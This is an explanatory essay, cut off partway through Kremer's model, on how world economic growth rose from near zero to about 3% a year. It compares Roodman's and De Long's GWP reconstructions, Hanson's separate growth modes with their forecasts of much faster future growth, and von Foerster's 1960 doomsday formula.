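# The rise of world economic growth from near zero to about 3% a year, and whether another jump is likely

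## How fast the world economy has grown since 10,000 BCE

World economic growth is the increase in humanity's total output over time. For most of the last 12,000 years, it was a small fraction of one percent a year, too slow for anyone to notice within a lifetime. Nearly all of it came from population growth, while living standards changed little. Since 1900, growth has averaged about 3% a year. Few economists doubt that this rise happened, but they disagree about what kind of event it was. Some accounts imply that growth could speed up again, while others give no reason to expect it.

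The usual measure of the world economy's size is gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of all goods and services produced in a year. Tom Davidson (2021) notes in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* that multiplying the number of people by their average income also gives GWP, since money spent on goods and services becomes somebody's income. This is the only practical method for ancient times, because nobody recorded total sales, but scholars can make informed guesses about how many people lived then and how poor they were.

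The growth rate is the percentage by which GWP rises in a year, and the doubling time is the number of years GWP takes to double. Dividing 70 by the growth rate in percent gives a good estimate of the doubling time. At 0.05% a year an economy doubles in about 1,400 years, at 0.3% in about 230 and at 3% in about 23. At 30%, Davidson's threshold for "explosive growth", it doubles in 2.6 years (the rule of 70 gives 2.3, because it slightly underestimates doubling times at high rates). Over a decade, an economy growing at 3% a year becomes about a third larger, while one growing at 30% reaches nearly 14 times its original size.

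Growth is exponential when the percentage rate stays constant, so that every doubling takes the same time. An economy that grows at 3% every year is growing exponentially, however large it becomes. Growth is superexponential when the percentage rate itself rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the last, as in an economy whose annual growth rate goes from 0.05% to 0.3% and then to 3%. An extreme case is hyperbolic growth, in which the rate rises with a power of the economy's size. If the rate doubles whenever the economy does, and the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500, then 250, then 125, and infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years. The formula therefore reaches infinity on a finite date, which no real economy can do.

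### From $1.6 billion to $73.6 trillion

David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, compiled a series in which gross world product (GWP) rises from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, a factor of about 46,000. The amounts are in 1990 "international dollars", which are converted from local currencies at rates that equalize purchasing power between countries, rather than at market exchange rates. The table gives his levels for selected dates. Each growth rate, calculated from these levels, is the compound yearly average, in percent, since the date in the row above.

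| Date | Population (millions) | Output per person ($) | GWP ($ billion) | GWP growth | Population growth | Growth of output per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 400 | 1.6 | – | – | – |
| 5000 BCE | 5 | 404 | 2.0 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| 1 CE | 168 | 467 | 78 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.003 |
| 1000 | 265 | 453 | 120 | 0.04 | 0.05 | −0.003 |
| 1500 | 438 | 625 | 274 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
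| 1700 | 603 | 658 | 397 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 1820 | 1,042 | 712 | 741 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| 1870 | 1,276 | 884 | 1,128 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| 1913 | 1,793 | 1,543 | 2,767 | 2.1 | 0.79 | 1.3 |
| 1950 | 2,528 | 2,104 | 5,318 | 1.8 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 1973 | 3,923 | 4,081 | 16,009 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 2000 | 6,077 | 6,057 | 36,806 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 2019 | 7,620 | 9,663 | 73,640 | 3.7 | 1.2 | 2.5 |

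At its average growth rate between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, gross world product (GWP) would have taken about 15,000 years to double. Roodman's GWP estimates imply a doubling time of about 2,000 years for the millennium after 5000 BCE. Davidson's figure for ten thousand years ago is between the two, at around 3,000 years. With so few data points, the estimated doubling time depends heavily on the period averaged.

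Early growth was also uneven. In Roodman's series, gross world product stayed at $88 billion from 200 to 500 CE and fell from $198 billion to $190 billion between 1300 and 1400, the century of the Black Death. Growth in the first millennium CE was slower than average growth over the previous five millennia. Davidson allows that the underlying growth rate may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1500 CE.

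### A climb over several centuries

World economic growth began rising well before 1900, although a popular summary has it close to zero until then and at 3% ever since. Growth averaged about 0.25% a year in the sixteenth century and 0.13% in the seventeenth. It then rose to about 0.5% between 1700 and 1820, 0.8% between 1820 and 1870, and 2.1% between 1870 and 1913. That last rate was already about eleven times the average for 1500–1700, and a further rise of about half brought growth to 3%.

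World economic growth averaged 3.1% a year from 1913 to 2019, but the rate varied widely. It averaged 1.8% through the two world wars and the Depression, then 4.9% from 1950 to 1973. The 1960s were the fastest decade, at 5.0%. Growth slowed to 3.1% for the rest of the century, then rose to 3.7% between 2000 and 2019.

The newest figures are in the lower part of that range. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) put world growth at 3.5% for 2025 and forecast 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). The 2026 forecast reflects both a war-driven oil shock and heavy investment in AI infrastructure, but growth of 3.1% would be unremarkable compared with the past half-century.

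The United Nations estimates the 2026 world population at about 8.3 billion and expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag* reported in July. The US Census Bureau's figure for the same month is 8.2 billion, with a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092, according to Tulsa Today's *Today is World Population Day* (2026). The Bureau expects 9 billion people by 2039, which implies population growth of about 0.7% a year. If that is right, more than three-quarters of the growth the IMF forecasts has to come from output per person.

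### More people, then richer people

Most growth in gross world product (GWP) before 1820 came from population growth, but since 1913 the larger part has come from rising output per person. GWP is population times output per person, so its growth rate is very nearly the sum of their growth rates. Between 10,000 BCE and 1820, population rose about 260-fold, while output per person rose only from $400 to $712. Population accounts for about nine-tenths of GWP growth over that period (measured in logarithms, so that the two parts sum). Between 1913 and 2019, population rose a little more than fourfold and output per person more than sixfold.

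Economists call the older arrangement a Malthusian economy, after Thomas Malthus, who described it in 1798. If farmers in such an economy adopt a better plough, output rises and people eat better for a time. More of their children survive, so the same land has to feed more people, until income per person falls back to near subsistence. Technical progress therefore leads to a larger population but hardly any lasting rise in income per person.

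If consumption per person was nearly constant, as the economist Robin Hanson (2000) observed, then a reasonable estimate of population is also a reasonable guide to total output until about 1500, when output per person began to rise. Someone who doubts that incomes stayed close to subsistence in, say, Roman Italy or Song China will also doubt the gross world product (GWP) figures for those centuries.

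As the world slowly left the Malthusian pattern, growth in population and growth in output per person sped up together for more than a century. Between 1820 and 1870, output per person began to contribute about as much to economic growth as population did. Population growth kept rising because death rates fell before birth rates did, a sequence demographers call the demographic transition. Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) reports that world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The exceptional economic growth of 1950–73 thus combined the fastest population growth on record with the fastest growth of output per person. If population had grown at its present pace in those years, the world economy would have grown by less than 4% a year.

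### The frontier and the countries behind it

World averages also mix two kinds of growth. Frontier growth is growth of output per person in the most productive countries, which have to find new technologies and methods themselves. Catch-up growth happens when poorer countries adopt technologies and methods that already exist elsewhere. It can be very fast, but it ends when the gap closes, as it did in Japan. Roodman therefore treats the frontier as the only possible source of permanent growth in world output per person.

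In the United States, output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, a pace Roodman calls remarkably steady. World output per person grew much more slowly than that for most of the nineteenth century, but faster between 1950 and 1973 (2.9%) and after 2000 (2.5%). According to Davidson, growth per person in the leading economies has been roughly constant since 1900, and world growth rose between 1900 and 1960 because of increasing catch-up by other countries. The peak in world growth in the third quarter of the twentieth century therefore reflects more countries growing quickly at once, on top of the population boom, and is not evidence that the leading economies had found a way to innovate faster.

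The IMF's latest forecasts show the same division. KBC's *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%* gives 2026 growth of 2.1% for advanced economies and 3.7% for emerging and developing ones. These rates measure growth in total output, not output per person, so part of the difference comes from faster population growth in poorer countries.

Roodman uses France for a longer view of growth at the economic frontier, because it was close to the frontier in both Roman and modern times and has unusually good records. Estimates from 1280 onwards are based on wages and prices in sources such as the accounts for work on Chartres Cathedral. French output per person barely grew between 1400 and 1820, rising from $1,853 to $1,867 in 2011 dollars. It then grew by 1.0% a year until 1870 and 1.4% a year from 1870 to 1913. It grew by 4.0% a year between 1950 and 1973, but France was then rebuilding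 after the war and catching up with the United States, so this period is a poor guide to growth at the frontier. From 2000 to 2019, output per person grew by 0.7% a year.

If poorer countries eventually catch up and frontier growth stays near 1.7%, world growth should settle at the frontier rate plus any remaining population growth. Even in the United Nations' high projection from 2019, population growth falls to 0.7% a year by 2100. Roodman adds these rates to get a conventional expectation of 2.5% a year or less. He goes on to question it, but it is a useful baseline, and it implies somewhat slower growth than today's.

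### Where the numbers come from

Every figure before the nineteenth century is a reconstruction. For population up to 1400, Roodman relies on the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. They worked from fragmentary records such as Roman and Chinese censuses, from judgements about how many people a given kind of farming could feed, and, by their own admission, occasionally from guesses. Roodman uses the economic historian Angus Maddison's figures for 1500 to 2010 and United Nations figures after that.

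Incomes are harder to estimate. Maddison's work dominates the field, and *The World Economy* brings together his estimates of output per person for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 and for increasingly frequent dates after that. Researchers in the Maddison Project have since revised some of these estimates, especially for Western Europe. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman assumes $400 a year, a little over a dollar a day, which was Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. Multiplied by 4 million people, this gives the $1.6 billion at the start of the series.

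Roodman fills the gaps between Maddison's early dates by assuming that income rises and falls in step with population. This is defensible over the long run but wrong in some cases. Historians think average income in Europe rose after the Black Death because the survivors had more land each, yet in the series world output per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400. The table's early figures for growth in output per person are therefore more assumptions than findings.

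Other scholars' estimates of ancient population mostly agree with these, rarely differing by more than 30%, although one estimate for around 5000 BCE is about eight times higher than the rest. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scholars copied and adjusted one another's figures. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that Maddison drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for everything before 1500.

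The estimates are less certain the further back they go. Kees Klein Goldewijk and colleagues, who maintain a database of past population and land use for climate modelling, give margins of error of ±1% for 2000, ±5% for 1900, ±25% for 1700, ±75% for 1 CE and ±100% for 10,000 BCE. They attach no probabilities to these ranges, so the margins are closer to expert judgement than to confidence intervals. Roodman uses the margins to give the oldest observations about a third of the weight of modern ones when he fits his models.

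If the estimate of 168 million people in 1 CE is off by up to 75%, the true figure could be anywhere from 42 million to 294 million. The upper figure is higher than the estimate for the year 1000, so even the direction of change over that millennium is uncertain. Errors affect modern growth rates much less. An error of 5% in the estimate of world output in 1900 would change the average growth rate over the following century by about 0.05 percentage points, which is small compared with 3%. It is therefore beyond reasonable doubt that growth is far faster now than in antiquity, but the pattern of growth within antiquity, and how much can be concluded from it, remain in dispute.

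The main alternative series, from J. Bradford De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C* (1998), goes back a million years and uses a different method. De Long found that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, world population grew faster when output per person was higher. Each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. If that link reflects Malthusian forces, one can estimate incomes before 1820 from how fast population was growing. The method gives an income of about $340 per person when population barely grows, and roughly $117 more when it grows by 0.1% a year.

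De Long then made a second adjustment, for new goods. Ordinary statistics value past output at recent prices, but they don't account for the fact that nobody in 1800 could buy an antibiotic or a telephone at any price. De Long judged that about three-quarters of world spending goes to kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, so he multiplied the growth of output per person since then by an extra factor of four, a step he called "somewhat arbitrary." He also published a version without this adjustment, and one that keeps it but holds income constant before 1500.

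| GWP ($ billion of 1990) | Roodman | De Long, preferred | De Long, no new-goods adjustment | De Long, constant income before 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 1.6 | 0.37 | 1.38 | 0.46 |
| 1 CE | 78 | 18.5 | 68.7 | 19.5 |
| 1000 | 120 | 35 | 131 | 30 |
| 1500 | 274 | 59 | 218 | 49 |
| 1700 | 397 | 100 | 370 | 105 |
| 1950 | 5,318 | 4,082 | 5,379 | 4,082 |
| 2000 | 36,806 | 41,017 | 38,282 | 41,017 |

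Without the new-goods adjustment, De Long's totals are close to Roodman's, and both give growth of a little over 1.5% a year between 1700 and 2000. The adjustment raises De Long's figure to 2.0% and sharpens the contrast between the modern period and everything before it. Roodman rejects both of De Long's steps. He argues that the quality and variety of goods also improved in many places between 800 and 1800, so correcting only for the years after 1800 exaggerates the break. He also doubts that a relation observed while the world was leaving the Malthusian pattern can describe the ages when that pattern still held. Maddison's later estimates give some support to this doubt. He found that world income per person fell slightly between 1 and 1000 CE and then rose by 1500, whereas De Long's method produces a substantial rise followed by a slight one.

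A third option is to start later. Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run* joins Maddison's figures to modern statistics in a series from 1 CE to 2025, in 2021 dollars. Starting then avoids guessing about prehistory but leaves out the spread of farming, one of the few earlier changes that might be compared with the modern rise.

There are three competing interpretations of this record. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, proposed that the world economy has passed through separate growth regimes, long periods in which the growth rate stays near one typical level, and that each regime has been far faster than the last. In Roodman's models, growth speeds up continuously as the economy gets larger, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions are parts of a single long acceleration. Many growth economists instead hold that the modern rise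 was a one-time event, caused by a change in the structure of production around the time of the industrial revolution, and that one such event gives little reason to expect another.

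## The view that growth comes in separate eras, each far faster than the last

Hanson first argues that most inventions have done little to change the growth rate. Writing, printing, steam engines and electricity changed how people lived, but none of them clearly changed the growth rate of world output by itself. By his count, only three developments since the first animals have done so: the arrival of human hunter-gatherers, farming and industry. Between these changes, the economy stays in what he calls an "exponential growth mode" and doubles at regular intervals.

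In *The Growth Groove Game*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson explains the steady growth rate within each era as a balance between two tendencies. People tend to try the best-looking ideas first, which slows growth, but a more powerful economy can explore more ideas, which speeds it up. He thinks these tendencies have roughly cancelled out in every era. He gives no reason why they should cancel so closely, and the main evidence that they do is the steady growth itself.

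### Fitting the eras to two million years of data

For his 2000 paper, Hanson took De Long's preferred series and replaced its oldest figures, which came from population estimates published in 1960. His new figures were ten thousand people two million years ago, based on genetic evidence, and half a million around 750,000 BCE. He then fitted a combination of exponential curves to the resulting 54 data points, measuring errors in logarithms so that a 10% miss counts the same in the Stone Age as today.

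The simplest combination is a sum. Each mode is a sector with its own constant growth rate, and world product is the total:

World product = hunting + farming + industry

Three terms fit the data visibly poorly, so Hanson added a fourth, with a doubling time of 58 years. He found no natural interpretation for it and thought it only helped the sum approximate a slow change from farming to industry. The four-term version had an average error of 1.8%, while the best hyperbola had an error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. This comparison is biased toward the sum, which can fit any series more easily because it has eight adjustable numbers and the hyperbola has three.

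Hanson's preferred version drops the fourth term and changes how the others combine. It uses a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula, which economists normally use to describe how easily one input can replace another:

World product = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the output of the older mode, y is the output of the newer one, and a is a number fitted to the data. For three modes, Hanson combines hunting with farming, then combines the result with industry, using a separate value of a each time.

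When a is 1, the formula is a plain sum, so two sectors of size 1 make an economy of size 2. When a is above 1, the economy is smaller than the sum of its sectors, because they compete for the same resources. Hanson's estimate for hunting and farming is 2.4, so two sectors of size 1 make an economy of only 1.33. This fits the history, since farmers and hunters wanted the same land and labour. When a is below 1, each sector makes the other more valuable. The estimate for farming and industry is 0.094, so two sectors of size 1 make an economy of about 1,600. Hanson attributes this to better farming freeing workers for industry and industrial technology improving farming.

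The table shows both fits, with Hanson's numbers of doublings converted into multiples. The mode before hunting is the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled about every 34 million years.

| Fit | Mode | Doubling time (years) | Began to dominate | Times faster than the mode before | Growth in world product due to the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Hunting | 230,000 | 2,000,000 BCE | 150 | 420-fold |
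| Sum | Farming | 860 | 4700 BCE | 270 | 180-fold |
| Sum | Unnamed | 58 | 1730 | 15 | 9-fold |
| Sum | Industry | 15 | 1903 | 4 | over 78-fold so far |
| CES | Hunting | 224,000 | 2,000,000 BCE | 160 | 480-fold |
| CES | Farming | 909 | 4856 BCE | 240 | 190-fold |
| CES | Industry | 6.3 | 2020 | 150 | over 580-fold so far |

The value of a also determines how long each transition takes. In a CES economy, the overall growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, and the newer mode's weight is y^a / (x^a + y^a). When a is large, that weight rises quickly. With Hanson's numbers, farming's weight goes from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years and industry's in about 430. Although the change to industry took less time, Hanson calls it smoother because it lasted 68 of the new mode's doubling times, compared with fewer than three for farming.

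In the CES fit, industry does not become the larger part of the economy until 2020, so much of modern activity outside farming has to count as "old". Hanson accepts that the labels therefore cannot be taken literally, and he looks for something that was already growing at the new pace before the economy as a whole was. His best candidate is science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product took around a century to double. He suggests, "though only weakly", that the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists distinguishes the present era.

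A quarter-century of further data also counts against this fit. If industry's true doubling time is 6.3 years, world growth should still be rising toward nearly 12% a year. Hanson's parameters imply growth of about 5% in 2000 and nearly 6% in 2026, for which the IMF forecasts 3.1%. De Long's adjustment for new goods adds less than a percentage point to recent growth, so it can't close the gap. The four-term sum, in which industry grows at a steady 4.7%, is closer to actual growth, although Hanson liked it less.

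In Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson also proposes a test against prehistory. He predicts that growth sped up smoothly from about 100,000 to 5,000 years ago, without the separate revolution in human behaviour that many scholars had placed 50,000 years ago. He cites reports of stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected, and of a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan full of objects typical of much later sites. These finds suggest that farming life had early roots, but a smooth change to farming is hard to reconcile with his own estimate of 2.4, which implies a sharp one.

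### From past eras to the next one

Hanson assumes that the next transition will resemble earlier ones in how much it speeds up growth and how much the economy grows beforehand. His forecast therefore treats the values from each past transition as samples of what to expect.

To estimate the next era's speed, he divides the present doubling time by each past speed-up. In the CES fit, the industrial economy doubles every 6.3 years, or 329 weeks. Dividing this by the speed-ups at the start of hunting, farming and industry gives doubling times of 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. Even at 2.3 weeks, world output would grow nearly seven-million-fold in a year.

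The predicted date of the next mode depends on how much growth a mode delivers before another replaces it. Industry had matched farming's growth by 1976 and hunting's by 1996, so by this measure the next mode was already overdue when Hanson wrote. The largest animal brains doubled in size about 16 times before humans appeared, and industry would match that in 2072. Hanson also counted only the doublings after a mode becomes dominant. Industry becomes dominant in 2020, so this method gives dates of 2067, 2075 and 2120. The four-term sum gives 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162.

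These dates span two centuries, and the choice between them depends on what one counts. Hanson found the same weakness when he refitted his models using only data up to 1900. The CES version then estimated industry's doubling time at 6.4 years, almost the same as with the full data, but it put the transition in about 2060 instead of 2020. As a result, it predicted 22-fold growth over the twentieth century. Actual growth was 37-fold, and the four-term sum predicted 35-fold. Hanson concluded that his estimates of timing were less reliable than his estimates of growth rates.

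Even if so few past cases can support a forecast, the speed is less certain than the three closely matching figures suggest. All three start from the 6.3-year doubling time, which the world has never reached. If industry's doubling time is about 20 years, as recent growth suggests, the economy grew only about 45 times faster under industry than under farming. Another speed-up as large as the one at the start of farming or industry would then give a doubling time of between one and five months. That would still be an astonishing change, but growth would be several times slower than Hanson's figure implies.

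### Why the forecast moved from months to days

The early version of the forecast had a much wider range. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) told a mailing list that the economy might move to a faster mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. By May 2000, the paper's abstract referred to doubling times "measured in weeks, not years" within the next century. The December 2000 abstract used "days, not years" for much the same estimates, since 1.3 to 2.3 weeks is 9 to 16 days.

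Most of the change in speed appears to come from the switch to the CES formula, since no new evidence about the economy ruled out a doubling time of four years. In the 2000 paper, the sum of exponentials still gives almost the 1998 range. Dividing its industrial doubling time of 15 years by its four speed-ups gives estimates of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years. The two slow estimates come from the unnamed 58-year term, which splits the change from farming to industry into two smaller steps. The CES formula removes that term, and with it the possibility of a modest speed-up. It also cuts industry's doubling time from 15 years to 6.3, which makes every remaining estimate faster. Hanson also revised the prehistoric population figures, but these affect only the speed-ups on either side of the hunting era, so they cannot explain why the slow estimates disappeared.

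The longer time horizon has a similar origin. The CES fit gives six dates. Two of them, 1976 and 1996, had already passed, and the other four ranged from 2067 to 2120, so "within 50 years" would have excluded them.

Hanson says in the December abstract that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode, and the paper's conclusion depends on future transitions resembling past ones. He was less guarded in an essay that Finney (2004) circulated in *Robin Hanson: The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, where he wrote that the pattern allows "a remarkably precise prediction": a doubling time of 7 to 16 days, beginning within about 70 years. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he gives a doubling time of a week to a month and says the change is either overdue or due by about 2075. That article starts from a doubling time of 15 years and speed-ups of 60 to 250 times, which give three weeks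 to three months. Its range of a week to a month requires the six-year doubling time from the CES fit.

Hanson wrote in the same article that "we would be fools if we confidently expected all patterns to continue", but that ignoring them would be foolish too. Holden Karnofsky largely agrees in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*. He sees no strong reason for growth modes to follow a particular pattern in timing or speed, but he treats Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess if they do. The pattern of past eras is therefore only weak evidence about future growth.

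### Why a new era would be hard to see coming

If Hanson is right, steady growth in world output is weak evidence about whether a new mode has begun. A new mode starts as a small sector, and a small sector hardly affects the total however fast it grows.

Suppose the world economy produces $100 trillion a year and grows at 3%, while a new sector worth $100 million, about the sales of one medium-sized company, doubles every year. The overall growth rate is the average of 3% and 100%, weighted by each part's share of output.

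| Year | New sector's share of output | Growth of the whole economy over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 0.08% | 3.1% |
| 12 | 0.3% | 3.3% |
| 14 | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| 16 | 3.9% | 6.8% |
| 18 | 13% | 16% |
| 20 | 37% | 39% |
| 22 | 69% | 70% |
| 25 | 94% | 94% |

For the first twelve years, the new sector changes world growth by less than half a percentage point, Hanson's figure for an ordinary yearly fluctuation. By year 20 the economy is growing at 39%, even though the sector itself is growing no faster than in year 1.

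Hanson's 2004 essay gives an example of a transition as gradual as the one to industry, but to a new mode that doubles in days. It assumes that total output is a plain sum of the output of each mode. In the example, growth is 6% in 2040 and still within its normal range in 2041. It then rises to 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044, 150% in 2045 and 500% in 2046. People who waited for the statistics before believing in the change would have only a few years to prepare.

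Looking for fast-growing sectors is of limited help, because most of them never transform the economy. According to Hanson, they almost always slow down as the size of the rest of the economy begins to limit them. When he wrote, computer hardware had been doubling every one to two years for decades without visibly raising world growth. While a sector is still small, it can be hard to tell whether it will take over the economy or stall.

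Hanson (1998) had himself given a reason to expect stalling. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, he argued that a technology can bring very fast growth only if it raises the return on almost every kind of investment, because whatever it fails to improve becomes a bottleneck. He thought it unlikely that any single technology could do this quickly, and expected the combined effect of many to take about a century and a half. Finney asked how this fitted with the later forecast. The 2004 essay gives at least part of an answer. About 70% of world income pays for human labour, so machines able to do nearly everything people do would have a broad enough effect. The forecast therefore depends on that technology as well as on the pattern of past eras.

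### Roodman's objections and Hanson's possible replies

Roodman objects that the terms in a sum of exponentials have no starting dates. If industry is a term that has always doubled every 15 years, it must already have existed among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, only too small to notice. Industry's part of world product was worth roughly $1 trillion in 1903, so forty doublings earlier, around 1300, it would have been worth one dollar a year for the whole world, and before that, less than any real activity could be worth.

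Hanson can reply that each term applies only after its mode of growth became possible. His 2000 paper discusses models in which a new mode requires an economy of a certain size, density or level of technology. In the 2004 essay he suggests that culture needed large enough brains, farming a dense enough population of hunters, and industry enough farmers. The early history of farming also fits the idea of a new sector growing inside an old one, since farming populations seem to have grown exponentially for several thousand years before they dominated. This reply removes the absurdity, but it makes the equation fitted to the data only shorthand for a different theory, with thresholds that Hanson did not estimate.

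It also brings him closer to the rival view, because if each mode begins when the economy reaches a certain size, growth depends on size. In one version of the idea in Hanson's paper, the chance of discovering a new mode is proportional to the scale of the economy. Growth then rises with size in a few large steps, rather than continuously as in Roodman's models.

Roodman further argues that a series of ever faster modes is superexponential. Suppose every mode lasts for eight doublings and is 150 times faster than the one before. If output doubles every two weeks in the next mode, that mode lasts 16 weeks, the one after it lasts less than a day, and infinitely many further modes fit into the day after that. Output then reaches infinity on a finite date, as in hyperbolic growth, even though growth within each mode is exponential. Hanson replies that he predicts one more transition, and he calls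 an infinite series unreasonable. He expects growth to meet physical limits at most a few decades after the next transition.

In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman also objects that Hanson's paper, like most of this literature, never systematically addresses how to measure a model's fit to the data. Hanson reports average errors, but he also says that the main misses come in waves lasting 500 to 1,500 years. Errors at neighbouring data points therefore tend to be similar, so 54 data points carry less information than 54 independent observations would. A small average error can't show that the eras are real or that three is the right number.

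If growth accelerates continuously, its rate should rise gradually as the economy expands, so a long period without acceleration is evidence against that theory. In the four-term version of Hanson's account, by contrast, growth levels off once a new mode has taken over, so we would expect decades of steady growth before another jump.

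## The view that growth speeds up continuously as the economy gets larger

The main rival to Hanson's account holds that growth has depended on the size of the economy throughout history, with no separate eras. Its best-known version dates from 1960, when three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois published a serious formula in a partly joking paper.

### The doomsday formula

Animal populations usually grow more slowly as they become crowded. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food until their numbers level off. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that people may be different because they can communicate. A larger population can form a larger and more capable coalition against nature, and so may grow faster. The three therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people, N:

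Growth rate = a × N^(1/k)

When k is 1, twice as many people grow twice as fast. The equation has the solution

N = K / (T − t)^k

where t is the date and T is the date on which the denominator reaches zero and N becomes infinite. They fitted this curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit had K at 179 billion, k at 0.990 and T at 2026.87, with a typical error of about 7%.

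The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November, a Friday in 2026. Yakovenko (2025) points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that it was also von Foerster's birthday. The exact day was a joke, since the margin of error on T was five and a half years.

With k so close to 1, each doubling takes about half the time that remains before T. In 1960, 67 years remained, so the next doubling would take about 34 years, the one after that 17, and so on. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted T to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran the curve backwards, which gives a plausible 200,000 people a million years ago but puts the first human 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

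The table compares the curve with Roodman's population figures and, for 2026, the United Nations estimate.

| Middle of year | Doomsday formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| 2019 | 24.8 | 7.6 |
| 2026 | 480 | 8.3 |

For three decades, the world had more people than the formula predicted. Actual population fell below the prediction only in 1993, the year IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) also gives. The growth rate fell below the formula's rate earlier. Both were about 1.9% a year in the 1970s, but in the 1980s the formula's rate rose to 2.4% while the actual rate fell to 1.7%. This explains why *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the formula's visible failure to the late 1970s.

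Births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Von Foerster and his colleagues had written that the world could avoid their doomsday by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, and according to IBTimes UK it is now slightly below half. A larger population no longer grew faster, so the formula's central assumption had stopped being true.

The formula's fit to earlier centuries also looks weaker than it did in 1960. The formula gives 95 million people for 1 CE, where Roodman's series has 168 million, and 187 million for 1000, where the series has 265 million. By 1700 the two are within 5% of each other. Ancient populations are uncertain enough to allow either the formula's figures or Roodman's, so the close fit in 1960 partly reflects which estimates the three engineers had found.

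Yakovenko repeated the exercise with population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that growth was roughly exponential until 3000 BCE and then accelerated slowly, on a path that would have reached infinity in 3130. Around 1693, the number of people added each year jumped about fourfold relative to that path. A curve like von Foerster's fits only from then until 2000, and it reaches infinity in 2030. Yakovenko attributes the jump to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels. If he is right, population growth did accelerate with size, but on two curves with a break between them, which partly supports Hanson's account of separate eras.

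Yakovenko then replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. The United Nations estimate for 2026 is already higher, although he uses World Bank figures, which run slightly lower. His curve fits the slowdown after 2000 well enough, but that fit is a poor guide to how population will change afterward.

### Why such a curve reaches infinity

The same mathematics applies to population and to gross world product (GWP). Let Y be the size of either one, and suppose that

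Growth rate = s × Y^B

where s is a constant and B is the scale effect, the power of Y with which the growth rate rises. The yearly increase in Y is the growth rate times Y, or s × Y^(1+B).

The trick is to follow Y^(−B), a quantity that shrinks as Y grows. By the chain rule of calculus, its yearly change is

−B × Y^(−B−1) × s × Y^(1+B) = −B × s

The powers of Y cancel, so Y^(−B) falls by the same amount every year. Anything that falls in a straight line reaches zero on a definite date, and when Y^(−B) is zero, Y is infinite. Dividing the present value of Y^(−B) by its yearly fall gives a simple rule:

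Years until infinity = 1 / (B × present growth rate)

Under the rule, a population with B of 1 that is now growing at 2% a year becomes infinite in 50 years. Any B above zero, however small, eventually produces an infinity. If B is zero, growth is exponential and the population never becomes infinite. The table shows how B changes the timing when the first doubling takes 20 years.

| Scale effect B | Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by | Length of the first five doublings (years) | Infinity after |
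|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | never |
| 0.55 | 1.46 | 20, 13.7, 9.3, 6.4, 4.4 | 63 years |
| 1 | 2 | 20, 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | 40 years |

### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster's image of a coalition against nature did little to explain how a larger population speeds up growth. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied a mechanism by combining Malthus's theory of population with a property of ideas that economists call nonrivalry. Any number of farmers can use the same design for a plough at once, although they can't all use the same plough. Inventing the design takes the same effort whether a hundred people benefit or a hundred million. A population twice as large has twice as many potential inventors, and everyone can use what any of them invents.

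Kremer's simplest model takes four short steps.

1. Output is A × p^α, where A is the level of technology, p is population and α is less than 1, because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Output per person is therefore A × p^(α−1).
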